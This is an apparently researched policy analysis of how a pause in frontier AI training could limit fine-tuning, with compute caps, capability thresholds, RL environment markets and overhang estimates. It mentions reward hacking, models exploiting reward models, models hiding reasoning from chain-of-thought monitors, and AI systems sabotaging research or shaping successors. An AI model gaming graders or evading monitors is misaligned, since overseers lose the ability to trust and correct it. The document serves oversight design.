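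The group also expects genuine safety research to advance capability. In its model of a slowdown, 25% of compute goes to published safety work and 5% to capability research. The safety work advances capability as much as another 5% would, which doubles the effective effort on capability. That second 5% is an assumption that no experiment supports. The group adds that fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak, though it thinks extra time would be more valuable later.

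Even 5% may be too much for a strict pause. For the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 chips in the earlier ledger, that is 360,000 chip-hours a month, more than twice what DeepSeek's disclosed spending on R1 would have bought. A company that used its whole share to improve capabilities would have to publish its methods, but the frontier could still advance, and every competitor could then use those methods. Publishing code and results also doesn't stop the company from using the model it has trained. During a pause, such a model should therefore have to pass the capability tests before the company deploys it or uses it to train another.

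AI Futures Project considers auditing competitive with publication. Auditors would check that companies were using the compute for safety research and estimate how much any discoveries would improve their frontier models. The government would then adjust the minimum based on those estimates. Companies could keep more of their work private, but auditors would again have to make the judgement that publication was meant to avoid. They would also need more access than companies have so far given outside evaluators.

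Publishing training examples is a poor fit for urgent repairs. If OpenAI published the examples it used to correct Astra's refusals, attackers could learn which requests the model used to accept and try them on older versions or on other companies' models. Instead, OpenAI could give the examples to an auditor in confidence and use paired tests to show that the model had not become more capable.

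## Preparing environments and reward models during a pause

A ban on training runs would still let developers prepare for the next ones. They could write practice tasks, improve the programs that score them, save outputs from existing models and test new algorithms on small models, then use all of this as soon as the pause ended. No frontier developer has paused long enough to show how much difference this makes, so the evidence consists of market figures, analysis and forecasts. It suggests preparation would matter little after a six-week pause but could matter a lot after a year-long one.

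### What developers can build without a frontier run

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment start-ups for Epoch AI's newsletter, give a working copy of Excel as an example of an RL environment. A task might be to make a table of revenue by region, and a grader compares the model's table with a reference solution. One such environment can support hundreds of tasks. For tasks without a single right answer, the grader may be a language model that scores attempts against a list of criteria, called a rubric.

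Developers can build all of this while their frontier model stays frozen, and they can use the frozen model to test tasks. RL needs tasks that the model solves some of the time, so several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A developer can measure this with inference alone. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 128 attempts of 10,000 tokens each take about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Testing 50,000 tasks would take about 36,000 chip-hours at the generation speed assumed in the earlier ledger, and the developer could truthfully record the work as evaluation.

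Builders can also use the frozen model to find weak graders. Interviewees most often said that a good environment resists reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. In coding tasks, for example, a model may look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the same code. Builders run the model, identify how it cheated, fix the flaw and run it again, often many times.

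Reward models are harder to prepare in advance. A pause on pretraining would allow developers to train them, and a ban on raising frontier capability probably would too, since the frontier model itself doesn't change. But a reward model built during a pause will have been trained only on the frozen model's outputs. Once training resumes and those outputs change, the frontier model may learn to exploit the reward model, as DeepSeek found in long runs, and developers may have to repair it.

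Stored rollouts have a similar limit. RL learns from attempts by the current or a very recent version of a model, so saved attempts become outdated soon after the weights start to change. They remain useful as examples for supervised training, like the stored synthetic text discussed earlier. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that developers already save records of earlier runs and use them in later stages such as mid-training.

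Small experiments can produce better algorithms, as with Khatri and colleagues' use of more precise arithmetic, but the improvements may not carry over to large runs. Scher cites industry reports that many ideas work in small tests but scale poorly, and research showing that the benefit of several important innovations depends on the size of the run. After a pause, a developer would therefore still have to test its most promising algorithms in large runs.

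Faster inference is a more certain gain. AI Futures Project warns that people would keep making inference more efficient even if a company had to use all its compute to serve customers. The same improvements reduce the compute needed for rollouts. In the earlier ledger, generation took 70,000 of the run's 122,000 chip-hours, so doubling its speed would cut the total by 29%. This work would be hard to forbid during a pause because it also makes products cheaper to run.

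### The market for environments

Companies pay very different amounts for an environment, depending on how closely it imitates real software and how hard its tasks are. The table lists the prices Barber and Denain collected, including one from SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
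| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year, according to Barber and Denain. Whether it did is not public. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on environments evenly over the year, its environment spending that quarter was about 2.5% of its compute and infrastructure spending.

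Suppliers have grown quickly, though most of the figures come from the companies themselves and include other kinds of data. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion* reports that Snorkel's annualised revenue rose from roughly $20 million to over $350 million in a year. Snorkel's experts design tasks and rubrics, and AI does much of the quality checking. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), the head of RL environments at Scale AI, a larger supplier, says that more than half of the company's training work involved RL by February, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

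A few AI companies account for most of the demand. The data supplier Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, according to a report by The Information relayed in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor agreed in July to buy Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for training agents, and raised $750 million in November at a $20 billion valuation. The funding suggests that investors don't expect demand to stop soon.

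At these prices, a developer spending $1 billion a year might stockpile about 58,000 tasks in six weeks, for $115 million at $2,000 each. Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 mathematics problems, which are much simpler, for their 100,000-hour run. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the start-up Mechanize that RL uses about $2,400 of compute per task. If that still holds, training on the whole stockpile would cost about $140 million, little more than Anthropic spends on compute in a day. A shortage of good tasks would then limit RL more than a shortage of chips, and six extra weeks of building tasks would help a developer restart faster.

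Part of this stock would soon lose its value. In *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026), Jerry Wu, chief executive of Halluminate, which builds environments for financial work, says the complexity of its environments has to double roughly every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models. Wu has an interest in saying so because he sells the replacements, but his reasoning is sound, since a model learns little from tasks it has mastered. Tasks don't get easier for the frontier model while it is frozen, but it may outgrow them quickly once training resumes. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding tasks when the success rate reaches around 70%.

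A developer can prepare for this by storing tasks that the frozen model never solves but a person has, which shows that they are possible. The model may begin to solve them after some training. But the developer can't know in advance which tasks will become useful, or what new tricks a stronger model will find to fool the graders.

### The overhang argument

Critics argue that a pause only stores up progress. Developers keep accumulating chips, algorithms and data, and when the pause ends, capabilities jump to where they would have been anyway. This stored potential is called an overhang. A sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress because safety researchers and the public would have less time to react to each new level of capability.

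AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* examines this argument for a cap on training compute. It concludes that rapid progress follows only if the cap ends suddenly, because developers escape it or the government lifts it, and progress can then largely catch up with its old path. If progress merely resumes at its old rate, a six-week pause leaves a developer permanently six weeks behind where it would have been. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between full catch-up and none, but doesn't claim to know where.

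Developers are unlikely to catch up fully after a pause because they learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a developer that had completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Progress also brings in revenue, investment, skilled staff, user data and AI tools for research, which support further progress. A pause weakens these effects to a degree that depends on its scope. If customers keep using existing products, the developer still earns revenue and collects usage data, so a pause confined to frontier training would allow more catching up than one that also hurt the business.

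AI Impacts doubts that a cap on compute would make algorithmic progress much faster, because researchers can't easily switch to algorithmic work and because some improvements only become possible or worthwhile at large scale. This argument seems less reassuring for RL, since engineers who can't start a large run can still build environments and repair graders, as some at Anthropic reportedly did during its November delay.

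A cap might end suddenly because it reached a fixed expiry date, a court struck it down, or a foreign advance alarmed the government. The harm would depend on how dangerous the models were by then. AI Impacts considers time more valuable for safety when models are close to being very dangerous, because researchers then have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of the problem. A jump in capabilities would shorten this valuable period.

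AI Futures Project supports slowing frontier AI development but shares part of the concern. Besides warning about data generated early for later use, it says an international agreement could leave large amounts of compute unused for capability work, which would be "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The group thinks the danger is smaller for a domestic pause, which it expects to last about a year at most.

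### How large the jump could be

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, a pause of t years stores up a gain of g^t, assuming that research continues at its usual pace. With g = 3, six weeks give

3^(6/52) = 1.14.

A run after the pause would therefore achieve as much as one with 14% more compute before it. With g = 60 the gain is 1.6, but that value of g is an upper estimate of how fast developers can catch up with results others have already reached, so it is probably far too high for the frontier.

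Chips also accumulate during a pause. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year (You). The last two columns assume that the compute available for training grows at the same rate but isn't used for training during the pause.

| Length of pause | Algorithms, 3 times a year | Algorithms, 60 times a year | Compute, 4 times a year | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.14 | 1.6 | 1.17 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
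| Six months | 1.7 | 7.7 | 2 | 3.5 to 15 |
| One year | 3 | 60 | 4 | 12 to 240 |

In the earlier example of an S-shaped curve, a model halfway to its ceiling scored 0.43. Multiplying its RL compute by 1.14 raises the score to 0.45, and multiplying it by 1.6 raises it to 0.51. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, so even the high combined figure for six weeks is well short of a new generation of reasoning model. The low combined figure for a year exceeds that tenfold increase.

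The low rate is the better guide for a frontier developer, and even that may be too high during a pause, because nobody could confirm that new methods work at full scale. But the calculation doesn't separately count new tasks and graders, which could make each unit of compute more productive. Most of the stored gain would have arrived without a pause, only more gradually.

### What a pause could do about it

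For a pause of several weeks, the best response is probably to permit preparation and accept a slightly faster restart. Barber and Denain point out that people can use the same environment for RL, supervised fine-tuning or benchmarking, so a ban on building environments would also reduce the supply of new tests, which auditors need when the old ones become too easy for models. A ban on preparation would also stop developers from improving graders, which serve safety as well as capability.

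A narrower rule could bar developers from buying environments. Inspectors could check contracts and payments, but Barber and Denain heard that AI companies were already doing substantially more of this work in-house. Suppliers would bear much of the cost. If foundation-model developers stopped buying from Mercor for six weeks, it would lose about $130 million in revenue at its first-half rate. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to doctors, lawyers and other contractors.

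Restricting algorithmic research would be harder, since many experiments need so few chips that inspectors can't reliably find them. Scher describes 28 ways to verify such restrictions and leaves open which research to ban. The most useful here is reviewing the code for training on large, monitored clusters to check that it contains no new methods that would advance the frontier. A company might discover a better algorithm on eight chips without anyone noticing, but it would have to use it in a large run to benefit fully. An auditor who had stored a copy of the company's training code at the start of the pause could compare it with the code for the first large runs after the pause.

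An AI system could screen the code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. The auditor would still have to verify that the system was given the code the company actually ran, and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the system. Checking the data is harder. Scher cites proposed methods for proving which data a developer used to train a model, but says they need more research. A developer could also register its research plans in advance, although it is hard to predict what research will lead to.

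Legal penalties might deter research that inspectors can't see. Scher estimates informally that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, a year's gain would fall from 3 times to about 1.12 times, even at the 10% level. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it assumes credible enforcement under an international agreement. A ban this severe would be disproportionate for a six-week delay.

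Another option is to restrict which models may help with the preparation. AI Futures Project suggests that, for AI research, companies be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. People could still write tasks and test ideas, but the newest models couldn't do this work for them at scale. The rule would also slow suppliers like Snorkel if it applied to them. Auditors would need to see enough of each model's activity to decide whether it counted as AI research.

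Requiring companies to publish new tasks and methods would weaken their incentive to prepare them, as with the published safety research discussed earlier. The price of exclusive rights suggests that AI companies care a great deal about keeping environments from competitors. But published tasks make poor tests, because developers can train on them, and companies outside the pause could use everything that was published. Chinese companies already buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese companies spend about $500 million a year with these suppliers, including an unknown amount on RL environments. AI Futures Project favours publishing all AI research under an international agreement but is less keen on the United States doing so alone.

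Resuming in steps after a long pause is the most direct way to deal with the overhang, because it limits how fast developers can use whatever they have prepared, even if no one detected it. AI Impacts recommends safety audits of training runs, or raising the ceiling gradually, rather than removing it on a set date. If the rules let developers use one doubling of the stored gain every three months, the 12-fold gain in the table would take about 11 months to release. The steps can't rely on compute limits alone, since a developer whose algorithms had become three times as efficient could make a threefold gain without exceeding the old ceiling.

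A gradual restart only works if the government keeps to it. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. It argues that a domestic pause is safe partly because the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. The government would then probably lift the ceiling all at once, and developers could immediately train on everything they had prepared.

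## Compute caps, capability limits and other ways to bound fine-tuning

A pause that still allows fine-tuning needs to limit it. Proposals would limit the compute used in a run, the capability of the resulting model, or a company's overall activity, such as how it divides its chips. None has been tested, so the evidence consists of the proposals themselves, argument and arithmetic. Developers can tell before a run whether it will exceed a compute cap, but the only treaty proposal that gives a number for post-training might have permitted the RL behind DeepSeek-R1. A limit on capability gains could have ruled R1 out, but only after DeepSeek had trained it. Combining compute and capability limits covers more cases than either alone, though the numbers remain hard to justify.

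### A treaty with a cap on post-training

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which set compute thresholds. The largest training run these four would permit ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. One sets a threshold for post-training, while another, by Miotti and colleagues, instead requires a licence for modifications that make a model more capable. Two also cap the speed of a group of chips, but this does little to restrict fine-tuning, because even at the lower cap, 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, a run of 10²³ FLOP would take less than three hours.

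The number for post-training comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a halt, possibly lasting decades, in progress towards AI far more capable than people, but existing applications could continue.

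| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Developer reports its code, data and expected compute in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Training runs that need approval may use only techniques on an official list. The treaty's technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

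Scher and colleagues intend the post-training cap for models created before the agreement. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so a treaty couldn't stop people from using them, but it could stop people from changing them substantially. Without the lower post-training cap, a developer could take one of these models and add almost 10²⁴ FLOP of RL.

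The wording goes further than that purpose because it defines post-training as any run after a model's pretraining, which includes runs on new models. A developer could pretrain a new model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, but an RL run of 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP would then break the cap even though the total stayed below 10²⁴. The articles on training also don't specify whether successive runs count together toward the cap. If each run counts separately, small live updates like Cursor's would never need approval, whatever their total compute.

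Scher and colleagues describe their compute thresholds as best guesses. They would prefer to limit what the trained model can do, but argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. They therefore use compute as a proxy and set the thresholds low to allow for improvements in algorithms. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

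### Three rules applied to two models

The European Commission uses a one-third criterion to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. The same criterion could limit fine-tuning. The table compares it with the 10²³ cap and with a hypothetical capability-change limit, under which training may add at most 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index, or about three months of frontier progress. The larger model in the table is also hypothetical.

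| Rule | RL of 10²⁵ FLOP on a base model of 5 × 10²⁶ | DeepSeek-R1, trained from V3 |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the base model's compute | Allowed; the limit is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ | Allowed; the limit is about 10²⁴ |
| 10²³ FLOP per run | Forbidden; 100 times the limit | Probably allowed |
| Gain of at most 3.5 index points | Unknown until someone tests the model | Forbidden; the gain was 6.6 points |

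Whether R1 would have stayed under the cap depends on the compute estimate. Epoch AI's figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP is less than a third of V3's pretraining compute but six times the cap. Scher and colleagues list R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total and V3 at 3 × 10²⁴, which also implies that training after V3 far exceeded the cap. But DeepSeek's published settings imply that its RL run on the base model used at most 8 × 10²² FLOP. If the later 80-hour run used the same compute per chip-hour, it used about 3 × 10²² FLOP. On these figures, each run is below the cap of 10²³ FLOP, and even the upper figures together exceed it only slightly.

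A cap meant to prevent large changes to existing models might therefore have allowed the run that greatly raised the model's AIME accuracy. Both runs would probably have needed approval, since they seem to exceed 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could have refused it if the official list didn't include this kind of RL, in which case their judgement would have mattered more than the cap.

For the larger model, a limit of one third of pretraining compute allows more than 1,600 times as much fine-tuning compute as the 10²³ cap. That third is over 50 times what V3's pretraining took, so a developer could transform the model without reaching the limit. The 10²³ cap is only 0.02% of the model's pretraining compute.

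A fixed cap also becomes stricter as models grow, because each token takes more compute. A budget of 10²³ FLOP is enough for 12.5 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters, but only 1.25 million on a model with a trillion. The smaller figure is less than a quarter of the number DeepSeek used in its run on the base model. This may be what a pause needs, since the largest models are usually the main concern. But better base models may learn more from each rollout, as Cursor's small test suggested, in which case a developer could need fewer.

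Whether a model meets the capability rule also depends on the baseline it is compared with. R1 improved too much over V3 to stay within the limit in the table. If the rule instead let any model improve up to the level of the best one available when the pause began, R1 might have been allowed, because OpenAI's o1 was already about as capable. This second version would suit a pause meant only to hold back the frontier, and it would let followers catch up.

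### Thresholds tied to safeguards

Pacing the frontier is one of five principles that Amodei wants in a law on frontier AI. According to the Spanish-language outlet Diario TI, he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A regulator would block the training or deployment of models that passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't suggest values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency would set. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally.

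Capability thresholds avoid the need to define pretraining or post-training. RL that took a model past a threshold would require better safeguards, while a bug fix that left it below would not. However, a regulator that wants to block training has to act before the result exists, which is why Scher and colleagues chose compute instead.

The difficulty is smaller for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because an auditor can measure how far the starting model is from the threshold, test saved versions during the run and stop it early. A model just below the threshold could be trained very little, because test error alone could make it appear to cross. Once a model had passed the threshold, permission for even a minor update might depend on whether the regulator still considered the model's safeguards adequate.

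Judging safeguards may be harder than measuring capability. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but doesn't know how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law while keeping a separate policy. He also worries that mandatory tests will have no consequences. If permission to train depends on "matching" safeguards, companies will have a strong incentive to report that theirs match.

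People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Companies could raise the limit as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

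The proposal is still far from a usable rule. Diario TI notes that it relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role. It builds on Pachocki's November proposal, but The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that another developer had agreed to the November version. Pachocki wants developers to stop at a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring chains of thought. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the perplexity range of 0.68 to 0.70 mentioned earlier is not a proposed ceiling.

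A fixed perplexity limit would also be unequal because models divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) observes that Anthropic's models would seem closer to the limit because they use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) studied two abilities that can make a model harder to monitor: reasoning without writing the steps down, and controlling what its chain of thought contains. Base models with lower perplexity were better at the first, while RL and training on model-generated data could increase the second. Both measures are imperfect proxies, but the result suggests that permitted RL could make a model harder to monitor without changing its base model's perplexity. For fine-tuning, OpenAI's proposal, which makes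 monitoring the first test, would therefore have to rely mostly on its other evaluations.

### Limits on the whole company

The AI Futures Project proposes limits on a company's whole operation. One would require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. Another 25% would go to published safety research, leaving 5% for everything else, which seems to include product fine-tuning.

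How much training the 5% allows depends on the size of the company's fleet. For the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 chips, it allows about three RL runs a month like the one in the earlier ledger. A company with a million chips would have 36 million chip-hours a month, or about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed, and could use all of it on one model. If its fleet quadrupled in a year, so would its allowance. A minimum customer share therefore slows a company's frontier development but doesn't bound the fine-tuning of any particular model.

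It also depends on what counts as serving customers. Rollouts from live RL would count towards the 70%, and so would rollouts that an outside firm generated as a paying customer. AI Futures Project's proposed bans on training on customer data and on buying AI-generated data would close these gaps.

AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for AI research would limit which models companies could use to develop new ones. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, a nine-month-old model would be about 10 points behind the newest. Nine months is much longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. The group expects the rule to slow progress less than compute shares would while models are relatively weak, and more once models can do much of the research themselves. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

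The rule would need to say when a model's training finished. If every update restarted the nine-month wait, a product that learned from use every few hours would never qualify for research. If updates didn't count, a company could keep improving an old model by RL and use it for research straight away. Requiring researchers to use a copy frozen nine months earlier would solve both problems, and products could still update freely.

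Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, argues against such restrictions. The author agrees that people must stay in control of AI development and supports laws to ensure it. But using AI to improve AI is a longstanding practice, and the author fears that policies aimed at it could stop progress in fields such as biomedicine and fail to account for the economic and security costs. The nine-month rule doesn't ban the practice, but researchers would have to use weaker tools, including when they work on useful products.

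The group's preferred option in principle is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same kind of access as an employee would estimate how likely a company was to cause a catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below, for example, 1% a month. Ordinary customer fine-tuning should add almost nothing to the estimate. A large RL run would need strong evidence of safety, and a company could keep its estimated risk low enough to allow the run by using safer but less efficient methods.

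That ceiling is very high. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ = 42%.

This is close to the 40% that AI Futures Project gives as an example of what regulation by the United States alone might achieve, compared with 75% at full speed. The group compares its ceiling with American aviation rules, which limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour, and admits that even 1% a month could be extremely hard to achieve. Nobody has shown that assessors can measure such risks, and the METR risk report the group cites as a precedent contains no numerical estimates. Companies would also press assessors for low figures, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked.

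### Foresight, checking, ageing and cost

| Rule | Can a developer tell before a run? | What auditors check | As algorithms improve | Cost to products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of base compute | Yes | Compute records for the run and the base model | Permits larger gains | Low |
| 10²³ FLOP cap | Yes | Compute records, and other chips for hidden runs | Permits larger gains | Low for small fixes; high for live RL if updates add up |
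| Capability threshold or change limit | Only by forecast | Tests before and after training | Still works if the tests stay hard enough | Developers may have to discard finished runs |
| Minimum customer share | Yes | Use of the whole fleet | Permits larger gains | Protects current service; leaves little compute for updates |
| Nine-month rule for AI research | Yes | What each model does inside the company | Older models may also improve quickly | Mostly indirect, through slower development |
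| Risk ceiling | Only by judgement | The company's safety evidence | Assessors can adjust | Depends on the assessors |

A fixed compute cap allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²³ FLOP two years from now could achieve what takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP today. A cap of 10²³ FLOP would have to fall to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP over those two years to remain equally strict. The estimate comes from language models in general, and RL methods may be improving faster or slower.

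A lower cap is harder to enforce. The draft treaty lets people keep groups of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Its drafters calculate that such a group could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. At that rate, it could reach the present post-training cap in 73 days and the cap needed two years later in about eight days. The drafters would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, and the list of approved techniques serves the same purpose. A product team would have to wait until a new technique was added to the list before using it in a larger run.

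Somewhat larger hidden facilities would also be a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images can reliably reveal unconcealed sites with about 10,000 H100-class chips. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive exterior. At the speed the treaty's drafters assume, it could perform 10²³ FLOP in about 12 days. Known facilities are easier to check because inspectors can monitor their chips individually, whatever the threshold. A cap is therefore more practical in a domestic pause that covers a few companies with known data centres than in a treaty that has to rule out secret projects anywhere.

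Measures of the model itself don't become outdated in this way. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, considers even perplexity much better than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. If that happens, a perplexity limit would reflect those advances and a fixed compute cap would not, though neither would reflect an equally large advance in RL.

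### A combined rule

A combined rule could use compute to decide how much scrutiny a model needs and tests to decide whether the training is acceptable. The version below uses the draft treaty's bands, but adds up all training done since a frozen copy was made at the start of the pause, including discarded rollouts. It also raises the upper limit for post-training to 10²⁴ FLOP and requires paired tests instead of approval by two governments.

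- **Up to 10²² FLOP:** the developer records the training and may proceed.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer may continue as long as regular tests show a gain of no more than 3.5 index points, or an equivalent margin on agreed tests.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** further training has to wait until the pause ends.

| Case | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair with 2,600 examples of 5,000 tokens, 100 billion active parameters | 8 × 10¹⁸ | Free |
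| The mathematics run that improved results on BoxNet | Up to 3 × 10²¹ | Free, despite the large gain on one task |
| RL for the customer-support model in the ledger | 10²³ | Allowed if it passes the tests |
| R1's RL | Up to about 10²³ | Needs tests and fails them |
| Live updates every five hours | 1.3 × 10²¹ each | Free for under two days, then tested; stops after about 163 days |
| RL on the 5 × 10²⁶ base model | 10²⁵ | Prohibited |

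R1 is the best argument for the tested band, because a cap of 10²³ alone might have allowed it. The tests would also let a developer train a support model without showing that its purpose was safety or asking two governments for permission. The drawback is that the developer would risk having to discard the result if the model improved too much. A run like the one in the ledger takes 122,000 chip-hours, worth about $244,000 at $2 each. Testing saved versions partway through would reduce the loss.

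The BoxNet run shows that a small run in the free band can greatly improve a particular ability, and this rule wouldn't require anyone to check for such gains. Auditors could test a random sample of models in this band against their frozen copies, and test all of them for a few especially dangerous abilities. Lowering the free allowance to 10²¹ FLOP would have brought the BoxNet run into the tested band if its compute was near the upper estimate, but every live update would then need testing too.

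The prohibited band is necessary because the tests are incomplete, and a long run on many kinds of task is more likely to produce an ability that no test covers. Large runs are also easier to find in the ledger. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, ten times the unexplained time in the earlier example of a 10,000-chip fleet.

The evidence does not single out 10²⁴ as the right upper limit. At 10²³, the live product would have to stop updating after about 16 days, which is too soon for any but the shortest pause. At 10²⁵, the product could keep updating for over four years, but a developer could also give a frontier model ten times as much RL as under a 10²⁴ limit before the prohibition applied. The choice depends mainly on how much the regulator trusts the tests.

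Algorithmic progress would affect the three bands differently. In the tested band, tests would show larger gains as algorithms improved, and auditors could respond. In the free band, a year of threefold progress would let 10²² FLOP achieve what takes 3 × 10²² today, and no routine test would detect the change. The free allowance therefore needs regular review more than the upper limit does, even though the runs it covers are much smaller.
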